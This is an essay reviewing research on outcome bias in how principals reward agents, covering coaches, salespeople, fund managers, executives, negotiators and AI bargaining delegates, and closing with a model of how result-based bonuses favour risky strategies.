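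American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* looked at a less carefully chosen set of shots. Players who scored from a big chance went on to play 67 minutes, 10% more than those who missed. Both older players and those under 23 benefited, even though a coach should already know how well an older player finishes. But converting a big chance takes some skill, so part of the extra playing time may be deserved.

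Coaches also seem to give results too much weight when they judge their own choices. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. A one-point loss gives almost the same information about a team as a one-point win. The coaches also made more changes after expected losses and after failures caused by factors beyond the team's control. In an earlier version about American football, Lefgren and colleagues found that coaches revised the offence even when the defence was to blame.

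Some of this could be sensible. Holmstrom notes that principals can save money by investigating only when a result is bad enough, and a coach with limited time may review the team's play only after losing. But the coach should then see that the offence played well and leave it alone. A coach might also make changes to satisfy an impatient owner, in which case the mistake could be the owner's. Either way, these coaches were judging their own strategies, so the study is better evidence of how people learn from results than of how they reward an agent.

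Jedelhauser and colleagues studied coaches as agents and club boards as principals in the top divisions of England, Spain, Italy, France and Germany from the 2016/17 season to 2020/21. Injuries to a team's own players might be due to its coach's training methods, so the researchers measured luck by the total number of injuries to key players on opposing teams. They counted a coach as unlucky if opponents had fewer of these injuries than the median.

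Luck had a significant effect on whether the board dismissed the coach, mainly when the club was doing worse than its target for the season. Most of this effect came from bad luck. Jedelhauser and colleagues think that directors under pressure are distracted, so they rely more on results and less on information that would put those results in context.

The dismissals may have other explanations. A board might try to calm supporters by sacking a coach it knows was unlucky, and Jedelhauser and colleagues accept that outside pressure probably plays a part. A club close to relegation, which would be very expensive, might also gamble on a new coach without blaming the old one. Directors may not even know that the coach was unlucky, because few will have counted the injuries at other clubs over several months, whereas everyone in the stadium can see a ball hit the post. The dismissals are consistent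 with outcome bias, but they are weaker evidence of it than the shots that hit the post.

### Salespeople

Sales managers usually judge people whose work they don't see. Marshall and Mowen (1993) studied these judgments in an experiment with students playing the manager. The students read about a salesperson who had to choose which of two companies to pursue for a large order. The sales department had recommended one as more likely to buy. The salesperson either followed or ignored the recommendation, and then either won or lost the order.

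The students considered only the outcome when they rated the salesperson's ability, effort and prospects for promotion. When they rated the decision itself, the outcome mattered only if the salesperson had ignored the recommendation. Jedelhauser and colleagues describe the findings more broadly, saying that the students considered only the outcome when they evaluated the salesperson.

Both patterns could reflect sound inference. Many participants said afterwards that a salesperson with inside information might be right to ignore the sales department. If so, winning the less likely order is a reason to suspect the salesperson had such information. A persuasive salesperson also wins more orders than a dull one, so winning one is evidence of ability even when participants know which customer the salesperson chose. Participants may have given the order too much weight, but the design can't show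 how much weight would have been right.

Real managers seem to respond in much the same way. In the early 1990s, 143 sales managers at a large American consumer-products company rated a fictional salesperson from 1 to 7 after reading about three of the salesperson's decisions. Managers who didn't learn the results gave an average of 4.26 when the decisions were sound and 3.33 when they were poor. Good results erased that difference, with averages of 4.75 for sound decisions and 4.76 for poor ones. Bad results lowered the averages to 3.41 and 2.74. These managers too may have taken the results as evidence of selling skill, though it is odd that the quality of the decisions made no difference to the ratings when the results were good.

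### Fund managers

Investors who choose a fund are hiring a manager, and they can look at years of results before choosing. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, found that investors put disproportionately more money into American equity funds that had performed very well in the previous period. They linked this partly to the cost of searching for a fund, since funds that advertise heavily or get into the news are easier to notice. Investors might therefore chase high returns without a firm view of the manager's skill.

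It isn't an error to prefer a fund with good returns, because returns contain some information about skill, but they contain little. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* describes Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's analysis of actively managed funds. Only the top 3% did about as well as one would expect of managers with just enough skill to cover their costs, and some of those managers may have been very lucky.

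Suppose, for illustration, that 3 managers in 100 are skilled. A skilled manager has a 30% chance of an outstanding year, while anyone else has a 10% chance. After an outstanding year, the chance that a manager is skilled is:

(0.03 × 0.3) / (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.106 ≈ 8%

The investor should think better of this manager than before, but should still bet heavily against their being skilled.

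In *Fooled by Randomness*, Heuer, Merkle and Weber (2017) tested whether investors take account of chance when judging fund managers' skill. In several surveys, they showed sophisticated retail investors experimental samples of funds. The investors judged each fund in isolation and paid too little attention to how much its returns varied.

Both mistakes make luck look like skill. If 1,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 of them will beat it five years running by luck alone. An investor who looks at one of these records and forgets the other 969 managers will be impressed. Volatility has a similar effect. Suppose two funds both return 5% a year on average, and their returns follow a normal distribution. A fund with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points will almost never return more than 20%, but one with a standard deviation of 20 points will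 do so in about 23% of years. A list of last year's best funds will contain many more of the volatile kind.

Hedge Fund Alpha reports that half of the investors in the surveys said they "cannot" or "can rather not" identify skilled managers. This evidence does point to a mistake, because the investors could see how volatile the funds were and how many there were. The mistake is to overestimate how much can be learned about skill from returns. It isn't quite outcome bias, because returns are some evidence of skill.

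### Executives who lose their jobs

A chief executive whose firm is doing badly may not be at fault if the whole industry is doing badly. The informativeness principle suggests comparing each firm with its rivals, because their results show how hard conditions were. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. If boards use it, chief executives should be no more likely to lose their jobs in a bad year for the industry than in a good one, other things being equal.

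Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, found that chief executives are more likely to be forced out when their industry does badly. They collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and worked out how much of each firm's performance reflected its industry. When that industry component fell from its 90th percentile to its 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled. In a 2006 version of the paper, a smaller fall, from the 75th percentile to the 25th, raised the probability by about 50%. A bad year for the whole stock market also made forced departures more likely, but the effect was weaker.

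Jenter and Kanaan found some evidence that the boards discounted industry conditions, and especially market conditions, but not by enough. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards filtered out these conditions, so the failure to discount them enough may not be a fixed feature of how directors think.

The result may reflect pressure from shareholders rather than outcome bias among directors. Industry figures are public, and boards have time and advisers to help interpret them, yet Jenter and Kanaan conclude that boards make "systematic mistakes in attributing performance". *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman and colleagues, 2014) quotes that conclusion but suggests that the mistakes may arise when shareholders have a strong influence on the decision. A director who expects investors to revolt might remove a chief executive while privately blaming the economy.

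A slump could also change what a firm needs. An executive who is good at expanding a business may be the wrong person to shrink it, and a board that replaces them isn't necessarily blaming them for the slump. Industry performance may not be pure luck, either. If several large banks lend recklessly and lose money, their chief executives are partly responsible for the industry's poor performance. Jenter and Kanaan concluded in 2006 that the standard model was too simple to explain the pattern, and considered several ways to extend it.

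Boards sometimes use results in line with Bayes' theorem. *Big Shoes to Fill* found that a chief executive is more likely to be dismissed for poor performance if the firm was doing well before they arrived. The quality of a firm's assets changes slowly, so if a firm with good assets starts to do badly, its new chief executive is a more likely cause. The effect was stronger where there was more uncertainty about the firm, and weaker for executives who had been in the job longer. Boards that were learning from results would behave like this, because each year's figures should matter less once they know the executive well. The study found no evidence that owners' biased views of ability explained the effect.

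These findings are compatible with Jenter and Kanaan's, because a board can reason well about what a firm's history implies and still fail to allow enough for a bad year in the industry. The dismissals look more like error than sound inference, but without knowing what directors believed or what pressure they were under, it is hard to be confident that they misjudged the people they fired.

### Executives who are paid for luck

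In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) defined luck as observable shocks to a firm's performance that its chief executive can't control, such as a jump in the world price of crude for an oil company. Using several measures of luck, they found that pay responded as much to a dollar of performance that came from luck as to a dollar from any source. Boards didn't appear to filter out luck at all, although they could have looked up the shocks.

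Bertrand and Mullainathan favor a "skimming" explanation, in which chief executives who aren't properly overseen gain control over how their pay is set and use lucky years to take more. They found that better-governed firms paid their chief executives less for luck. In more recent American data, pay for luck was present from 1997 to 2006 but declined over the following decade, after new rules made firms disclose more about executive pay. We would expect that decline if weak oversight had been part of the cause. But it doesn't rule out bias among directors, because tighter oversight might also make them think harder about luck.

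A competent board might also choose to pay for luck, for example when it awards bonuses at its own discretion. A chief executive can't easily enforce a promise of such a bonus, and will work for it only if they expect the firm to pay. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that good luck can make it easier for the firm to keep its word. It may then be efficient to promise larger bonuses for lucky years, because those are the promises the executive will believe.

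Another possibility is that filtering out luck isn't worth the effort. Holmstrom's proof shows that free extra information has some value, but doesn't show how much, and he notes that the value can be negligible. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) examines which settings make the benefit smallest, to judge whether firms are right to leave relative performance out of contracts. A contract based on the share price alone is simple, and a wealthy executive may not mind the added risk much.

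A board may also have to raise a chief executive's pay to match what other firms would offer, even if it knows the executive was lucky. Amore and Schwenen, in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs*, found that luck at one firm helps chief executives move to another, where they become both chief executive and chair. They also earn more there, even compared with others in their new industry. A board that raised pay to prevent such a move would be responding to the market, and any misjudgement would be the rival firm's. Lucky executives tend to move to firms that few analysts follow and that face less competition, where outsiders are less likely to notice a poor appointment and the firm can better survive one.

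None of these explanations requires a board to think that a lucky chief executive made better decisions. So Bertrand and Mullainathan's results show that luck affected pay, but not that outcome bias was the reason.

Amore and Schwenen's findings suggest how luck can keep affecting a career after the people who saw it are no longer involved. Gauriot and Page's article in The Conversation gives an example from Dutch universities. Young researchers who only just won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed one. The winners didn't publish more in the following years, but they attracted much more funding. The article suggests that later funders may have taken the first grant as a sign of quality. If so, each funder could have been making a reasonable inference from the CV, without knowing how close the original decision had been.

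## Are negotiators and AI delegates rated the same way?

How good a negotiated price is depends on the most the other side would have paid, which the principal rarely finds out. Suppose a homeowner would accept anything above $400,000, and the agent sells for $415,000. If the buyer would have paid at most $420,000, the agent won three quarters of the $20,000 available. If the buyer would have paid up to $460,000, the agent won only a quarter of the $60,000 available. The homeowner sees the same price in both cases. Principals in the laboratory could often work out from a die roll what the other choice would have brought, but a seller almost never learns what asking for more or waiting another week would have achieved.

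The homeowner therefore needs another reference point, such as a valuation, a neighbour's sale or a figure the agent mentioned at the start. Luck can affect the reference point as well as the price. For example, the neighbour may happen to sell for a record sum the week before.

### When the other side says yes too quickly

In two scenario experiments and a simulated negotiation, Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002) found that negotiators whose first offer was accepted at once were less satisfied than those who had to haggle, even when their deal was as good or better. They were less satisfied because they started thinking about how they could have done better. *Relief versus Regret*, by Kray and Gelfand, builds on this finding with three more experiments that test whether the reaction depends on the negotiator's gender.

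The regret has some basis, since an instant yes does suggest that the other side would have paid more. But it doesn't follow that the offer was a mistake. Suppose the owner can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the house is worth $400,000 to them if the buyer refuses. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $400,000 and $440,000. An asking price of *p* then gains, on average:

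(p − 400,000) × (440,000 − p) / 40,000

This is highest when *p* is $420,000. If the buyer says yes, their limit must have been between $420,000 and $440,000, or $430,000 on average, so the owner has probably missed out on about $10,000. But $420,000 was the best price to ask, and an owner who knew these odds and marked the agent down after the quick yes would be showing outcome bias.

*The power of lost alternatives in negotiations* found a similar split between results and satisfaction. Negotiators who had lost an attractive alternative aimed higher, made more aggressive first offers and got better deals than others, but they were less satisfied because they compared the deal with the one they had lost. For example, a homeowner who has lost a $430,000 offer may negotiate the next buyer up to $420,000 and still feel cheated.

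In both lines of research, people judged deals they had made themselves. They would plausibly blame an agent too, but that is an inference. In Gurdal and colleagues' experiment, principals paid an agent less for choosing the safe option when the lottery would have won, so people do sometimes hold others responsible for missed gains.

### Agents who promise a lot

An agent can also supply the reference point by telling the principal what to expect or showing them a planned offer. *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation*, a thesis of three studies, examined how this affects constituents, the people a representative bargains for. The first study used an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

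Constituents tended to choose representatives whose offers matched their own expectations. Whether the offers matched also affected how constituents rated the representatives' performance and how likely they were to rehire them, regardless of how the negotiation ended. Offers that were too high had the same effect as offers that were too low. Constituents didn't learn to overcome the bias with repetition. The thesis links the pattern to naive realism, people's belief that they see the world as it is and that any reasonable person would agree with them.

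Willard (2016), in *Judgment and decision-making bias in representative negotiation selection and evaluation*, found that constituents rated highly optimistic representatives above more realistic ones, even when the optimists failed to deliver. Six further studies tested possible explanations. This bias appeared even when constituents hadn't chosen the representative, so they weren't just defending their own choice. It also appeared when the negotiation was about avoiding losses. Measures of constituents' own optimism and sense of power did little to explain it, and the evidence was mixed on whether a bold offer changes how risky the negotiation seems.

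These two accounts aren't fully consistent. If constituents dislike offers above their expectations as much as offers below them, an optimist should do well only with constituents who are optimistic too. Willard limits the conclusion to representatives who overpromise "reasonably", so their offers may still have been close to what constituents hoped for.

Willard's findings complicate the claim that principals rate agents by results. Suppose two agents each sell a house for $410,000, after the first promised $430,000 and the second promised $410,000. An owner who looked only at the price would rate them equally, while one who compared the price with the promise would prefer the second agent. The findings suggest that many owners would prefer the first.

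This doesn't show that those owners would ignore luck, because these studies compared representatives who made different offers. Owners could prefer optimistic representatives even after they fail, and still rate them much higher when they succeed. For example, an owner could favour the agent who promised $430,000 and also think better of that agent if a generous buyer turned up.

Constituents who rate an offer are at least rating something the representative decided, but they seem to judge it by whether it matches what they already thought, which is a poor test of its quality. Willard found that representatives can change how constituents behave in the negotiation by giving them information about the possible outcomes. An agent who wants a fair rating may therefore benefit from explaining the range of likely prices before making an offer.

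### Can users tell when an AI delegate bargains badly?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI delegates haggled over real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The delegates then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without asking their users for approval.

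Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know which copy would count or how the copies differed. The copy that counted used only Opus, and its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

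The mixed markets showed what a stronger delegate was worth:

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are large. In one case, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and agreed to a lower price. The price estimates may slightly overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because delegates chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

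Participants' opinions of the deals made by Opus and Haiku differed much less than the prices did. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average near 4 can hide unfair deals, since deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out. But participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set.

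The survey was too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They may have noticed a difference too slight for a survey of this size to detect. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The satisfaction estimate is also consistent with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a preference for Opus of about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale.

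The difference was surprisingly slight, given that the survey showed participants their results from all four markets, so the owner of the ruby could have seen both prices. Participants may have cared more about which things they had bought and sold than about a few dollars. One employee's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and no discount would make up for that. A user would normally see only one deal and have even less to compare it with, so a seller who would have taken $30 for the ruby might be delighted with $35.

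A result can sway a rating only if the principal can tell whether it is good or bad. If users can't see the difference between $35 and $65, they can't penalise a delegate for weak bargaining or credit it for a lucky price. They can still see whether there was a deal and whether the price met the figure they had in mind, so any outcome bias among users of AI delegates will probably be strongest for these results. This is an inference, because Anthropic didn't vary luck while keeping a delegate's behaviour the same, and participants rated their deals, not the delegate's decisions.

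Project Deal also raises the possibility that users rate a delegate by its manner. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had named in their interviews. Otherwise, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid or received. If Willard's findings apply to machines, users who ask for tough bargaining may still rate a tough delegate highly because it bargained as they expected, but nobody tested this.

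### Rating the person who used an algorithm

When a human agent leaves a decision to an algorithm, the principal could hold either of them responsible. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), agents could invest a principal's money themselves or let an algorithm do it, and the principal then rewarded or punished the human agent. Principals showed outcome bias whether the agent or the algorithm had invested the money.

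An earlier account of the experiment, in Ismagilova (2023), *Human technology interaction*, gives the figures. About 800 people in Britain took part in the main sessions, which used the same gamble as the Tilburg game. Principals could raise or cut the agent's pay by up to 50 points. Those who decided before learning the result gave 20.6 points on average. Those who decided afterwards gave about 32.4 if the gamble had won and 11.4 if it had lost.

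Using the algorithm made no significant difference to any of these rewards, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A loss lowered agents' rewards by 10.3 points if they had used the algorithm and by 8.2 if they had made the investment themselves. The margin of error on that two-point difference is about ten points in either direction, as large as the penalty itself.

Ismagilova also suggests that agents who want to avoid punishment should leave the riskiest investments to the algorithm, because when agents invested themselves and lost, principals punished them more for larger investments. The figures for large investments don't consistently support this. When agents staked everything and lost, principals took an average of 17.5 points from those who had made the investment themselves and gave an average of 13.3 to those who had used the algorithm. But when agents staked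 three quarters and lost, principals gave an average of 10 points to those who had made the investment themselves and took an average of 13 from those who had used the algorithm. These averages come from very small groups, since only 73 agents in the whole experiment staked three quarters or more.

Agents made similar choices whether the principal rewarded them before or after seeing the result. In both cases, they invested 43% of the money on average, and about half used the algorithm. They had little chance to learn that luck would matter, because Ismagilova collected their choices before matching them with principals.

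The algorithm in this experiment picked at random from investments that people had made in an earlier session. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a human can avoid blame by delegating to a machine than about how principals would rate a capable AI delegate.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found some evidence that delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine another person's bonus. For about half the participants, the substitute was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One answer, drawn at random from the chosen set, determined whether the other person received the bonus. That person could then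 raise or cut the decision maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4.

| Whose answers counted | Average reward after success | Average reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers (algorithm available) | 23.78 | 8.53 |
| Algorithm's answers | 27.00 | 12.96 |
| Own answers (human substitute available) | 20.28 | 7.29 |
| Human substitute's answers | 20.94 | 8.26 |

After a failure, people gave 4.43 points more to someone who had relied on the algorithm than to someone who had relied on their own work. When the person had relied on a human substitute instead, the difference was 0.97 points and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

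That conclusion requires the 4.43 points to be reliably larger than the 0.97, and it isn't enough that one is significant and the other is not. Based on the published p-values, a gap this large would appear about 20% of the time if there were no real difference between the two groups. People also gave 3.22 points more for relying on the algorithm after a success, so the extra leniency may not be specific to failure. Feier and colleagues call their findings a first indication that needs replication.

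The result had a much larger effect. Success raised the reward by 13 to 15 points in every row of the table, even though participants stated their rewards for success and failure side by side and could easily have made them equal. Failure lowered people's rewards by about as much when they had used a substitute as when their own answers counted. Their own failure was some evidence that they were bad at puzzles, but a single wrong answer from a substitute was little evidence of whether using it had been sensible.

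People sometimes treat someone worse for using a machine. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders could either decide for themselves whether to trust a borrower with money or leave the decision to a person or an algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm. Their explanation was that the lender had put in little effort and wasn't really involved.

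These borrowers were reacting to an act of trust, and participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment to a success or failure. People who delegate to a machine might get less blame for failures and less gratitude for favours. If so, a home buyer might be less willing to return a concession when the seller uses an AI delegate, but the lending experiment didn't involve bargaining.

### Judging the machine itself

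Evidence on how people judge the AI itself is more relevant to an AI delegate that works directly for its user. Ismagilova cites two such studies, neither of which involved negotiation. Bankins and colleagues found outcome bias in judgements of AI decisions about managing staff, and Formosa and colleagues found it in judgements of both humans and AIs allocating medical resources.

A user also has to decide whether to rely on a delegate again, which depends on how they expect it to perform. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how people form such expectations. They recruited 900 participants online and analysed responses from 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each listing eight attempts as successes or failures, and said for each record whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed.

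Everyone saw the same records, but the stated source differed between groups. One group was told that the records came from AI models predicting share prices, and another that they came from people making the same kind of prediction. A third group was told that each success or failure came from rolling a die against a threshold that stayed the same throughout the record.

Participants were more willing to count on success after a mostly successful record than after the same record with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical device.

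The difference between AI and dice is clear, but the difference between AI and humans is doubtful. It wasn't significant when Herold and colleagues compared one average per participant, but it was highly significant in a regression using all 19,440 answers. That regression probably makes the difference look more certain than it is, because it allows for some participants being more optimistic overall but not for some reacting more strongly to a good record.

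People learned too little from the dice, so their stronger reaction to AI was not necessarily a bias. The threshold was fixed but unknown, so past rolls were good evidence about the next one. If each of the six thresholds was equally likely, a die that had succeeded six times out of eight would succeed again about 70% of the time, and one that had succeeded twice would do so about 30% of the time. A participant who reasoned this way would always count on the better record and never on the worse one, a difference of 100 percentage points. The actual difference was smaller, perhaps because many participants expected a run of luck to end. How much they should have learned from eight share-price predictions is less clear, because it depends on how much forecasters differ in skill.

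Later in the experiment, luck may have affected which source people chose. Participants learned how many of their guesses had been right, then chose an AI model or a human as the source of one last record. Herold and colleagues had randomly given half of the participants ninth outcomes that usually matched the most common guesses (favourable) and the other half outcomes that usually did not (unfavourable). Among people who had been judging AI predictions, 65% chose AI again after favourable outcomes and 47% after unfavourable ones. Among those who had been judging human predictions, 25% and 12% respectively chose a human again.

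Herold and colleagues planned to test whether this feedback affected AI and humans differently, and found no significant difference. The feedback did make people significantly more likely to stay with their source overall, but only in an unplanned analysis that left out the number of correct guesses. Leaving it out was reasonable because the feedback worked by changing that number. Even so, people's choice to stay or switch isn't clear evidence of outcome bias. Participants didn't know that chance had decided whether their guesses would look good, so those with low scores could sensibly conclude that their source was hard to predict. They were also reacting to their own scores, not to how well the AI or human had performed.

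A user who relies on several AI systems must also work out which one caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Two AI advisors recommended how many of five aircraft to send on defence and how many on attack. The player made the final decision each minute for up to seven minutes, and saw the final score at the end. The analysis covered 26 players, who each played six games.

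Neither advisor was perfect, but mistakes in defence lowered players' scores more than mistakes in the timing of attacks. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually, whereas the defence advisor tended to recommend sending them immediately and in batches. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack advisor preferred, often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same overall approach to defence.

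Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong advisor. They also mention that holding back an attack keeps aircraft in reserve in case the carrier needs defending, so players may have held back without thinking that the attack advisor was at fault. The researchers identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, not from a proof. Players who departed from the advice also soon faced different situations and received different recommendations.

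The study shows how players changed their strategy after losing, but not how they rated the advisors. Parakh and Feigh asked players after every game how much they trusted each advisor, but they haven't yet analysed the answers. Those ratings could show whether a loss damages trust in the advisor that caused it, in the other one or in both.

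## Which strategies does outcome-biased reward favour, and do agents adopt them?

Judging agents by results can be unfair to the unlucky ones, and it also gives agents who expect it a reason to choose whatever will probably look good afterwards, even if another choice would serve the principal better. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to spend public money on a dike. In most years there is no flood, and a voter who judges by results sees only wasted money. That voter may vote out the politician who built the dike, even after wanting it built.

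### A principal who rewards the worse option

In Loewenfeld's model, an agent chooses between two options for a principal. The principal sees the choice, learns what both options would have paid, and then decides whether to give the agent a fixed bonus. The agent gets the bonus if:

λ × [u(obtained) − u(forgone)] + (1 − λ) × [EU(chosen) − EU(other)] > 0

Here u(obtained) is how much the principal values the payoff they received, and u(forgone) is how much they would have valued the payoff from the other option. EU is expected utility, the average value of an option across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The first bracket compares how the two options turned out, and the second measures decision quality. The *outcome weight*, λ, is how much the rating depends on the result instead of on decision quality. It ranges from 0, where the principal rewards the better decision whatever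 happens, to 1, where the principal rewards whichever option turned out better.

The formula follows from Baron and Hershey's idea that people who know a decision's result pay too much attention to it when they judge the decision. In the model, a principal who sees a result that had probability *q* gives it a weight of q + λ(1 − q) and shrinks the weights of the other possible results to match. With a λ of 0.5, a result that had a one-in-three chance is weighted as if its chance had been two in three.

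Loewenfeld's main example consists only of payoffs, but it is easy to restate as a negotiation. Suppose a homeowner's agent can either haggle patiently or set the buyer a deadline. The buyer is one of three equally likely types, which the agent can't tell apart beforehand. The table gives the seller's gain over their lowest acceptable price.

| Kind of buyer | Haggling (option G) | Deadline (option B) | Which gains more? |
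|---|---|---|---|
| Proud, and walks away from a deadline | $11,000 | $0 | Haggling, by $11,000 |
| Eager, and pays up to meet a deadline | $6,000 | $10,000 | Deadline, by $4,000 |
| Short of money, but in a hurry | $1,000 | $5,000 | Deadline, by $4,000 |

Haggling gives equal chances of $11,000, $6,000 and $1,000, an average gain of $6,000. The deadline gives equal chances of $10,000, $5,000 and $0, an average of $5,000. Haggling is the *dominant option*, meaning that its chance of reaching any given payoff is never lower than the deadline's, and is higher for some payoffs. Anyone who prefers more money to less should want the agent to haggle, however they feel about risk.

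Now suppose that the agent haggles, the buyer turns out to be eager, and the seller values every dollar equally. The formula gives:

λ × (6,000 − 10,000) + (1 − λ) × (6,000 − 5,000) = 1,000 − 5,000λ

If λ is above 0.2, this is negative and the agent gets no bonus. The result is the same for a buyer who is short of money. A seller with λ above 0.2 therefore rewards haggling only when the buyer is proud, which happens one time in three, and rewards the deadline the other two times. An agent who wants the bonus should set a deadline, even though the seller would rather they haggled.

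The problem disappears if the deadline's gains come from different buyers. Suppose the deadline gains $5,000 from the proud buyer, nothing from the eager one and $10,000 from the one who is short of money. The chance of each gain is the same as before, but haggling now does better with two of the three buyers, so even a seller who looks only at results rewards haggling more often. The biased seller is in effect counting how often each option wins, which depends on which payoffs occur with the same buyer as well as on how good each option is.

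A dominant option can lose out in this way only if the seller knows what the other option would have achieved. Sellers rarely know this, so they may judge the price against a fixed reference point instead. The dominant option will then please them at least as often as the other option, because it is at least as likely to reach any given price. However, a seller who uses a fixed reference point can still reward an option that is worse on average, if that option usually comes out just above the reference point and sometimes falls far below it.

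### Too much risk, or too little

Setting a deadline in this example is a *negatively skewed strategy*, one that usually does slightly better than the alternative and occasionally does much worse. More extreme cases are easy to construct. Suppose an agent has a good offer in hand and can push for another $5,000. Nine buyers in ten agree, but the tenth leaves, and the seller ends up $60,000 worse off. Pushing changes the seller's gain by an average of:

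0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $60,000 = −$1,500

By the formula, if a seller's λ is above about 0.23, an agent who pushes earns the bonus whenever pushing works, which is nine times in ten. If the seller knows how each buyer would have reacted, an agent who takes the offer earns the bonus only the one time in ten that pushing would have failed.

Outcome bias can also discourage risks worth taking. Suppose that keeping a house on the market for another month usually costs the seller $5,000, but one time in ten brings in a buyer who pays $60,000 more. Waiting is worth $1,500 on average, but nine times in ten a seller who judges by the result will think the agent should have sold at once. Outcome bias therefore favours whichever strategy wins most often, which means too much risk when losses are rare and large, and too little when gains are rare and large.

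Loewenfeld suggests that this might help explain why companies avoid research projects that will probably fail but could pay off hugely, and why people who manage other people's money often take risks that usually bring small gains but occasionally cause very large losses. Both are conjectures. A fund manager who shares in the profits but not the losses has a reason to take such risks even if every investor judges the decisions perfectly.

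The argument also assumes an all-or-nothing bonus. When pushing goes wrong, the agent loses one bonus, whether the seller has lost $6,000 or $60,000. If the seller instead scaled the reward to how good or bad the choice looked afterwards, the rare disaster would cancel out the nine small successes, and pushing would no longer pay.

People sometimes react more strongly to rare results. In an online election experiment, politicians chose how much of a voter's money to gamble, and the voter decided whether to re-elect them. A loss hurt the politician's chances only when it had been the less likely result. A win made no significant difference, whether or not it had been likely. Voters like these would discourage a gamble that usually wins, because the politician gets no credit for the wins and takes the blame for the occasional loss. Whether real principals favour negatively skewed strategies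 therefore depends on how much harsher they are after a large, unusual loss than after a small, common one.

### What principals rewarded

In spring 2023, Loewenfeld tested the model at the Toulouse School of Economics with 141 pairs of principals and agents, most of them students. The agent chose between two options, a virtual wheel of fortune determined what each would pay, and the principal received the payoff from the chosen one. The principal also gave a €10 bonus either to their own agent or to another agent picked at random, so principals couldn't save money by refusing their own agent the bonus. When deciding on the bonus, 73 principals knew the result and 68 knew only what the agent had chosen.

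They did this for four main pairs of options, each with a dominant option. In the first pair, the dominant option paid €19.98, €10.76 or €1.54, while its rival paid €1.09, €19.53 or €10.31. The dominant option was only 45 cents better on average, so a λ of 0.05 would be enough for a principal to reward the worse option more often. In the fourth pair, the dominant option was €5.23 better, so λ would have to be about 0.9 for the same to happen. Each pair also appeared with its payoffs reordered so that the dominant option paid more two times out of three.

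Principals had no trouble seeing which option was better. When they chose for themselves at the end of the experiment, they picked the dominant option 94% of the time. Their bonuses were another matter:

| When the principal decided on the bonus | Bonus rate for the dominant option | Bonus rate for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result, all four pairs | 85.7% | 33.8% |
| After the result, first pair, when the worse option usually won | 61% | 67% |

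The six-point gap in the second row is small but statistically significant. The 67% itself is doubtful, because Loewenfeld also reports that the bonus rate for the worse option ranged from 17% to 83% across the three possible results, which means the three rates can't average more than 61%.

The model's prediction is clearer in individual principals' behaviour. More than half of the 73 principals rewarded the two options in the first pair equally often. Of the rest, 22 (71%) rewarded the worse option more often, despite choosing the dominant one for themselves. Only 6 of the 68 principals who decided before the result did this, and only 3 of the 73 did so when the dominant option usually won.

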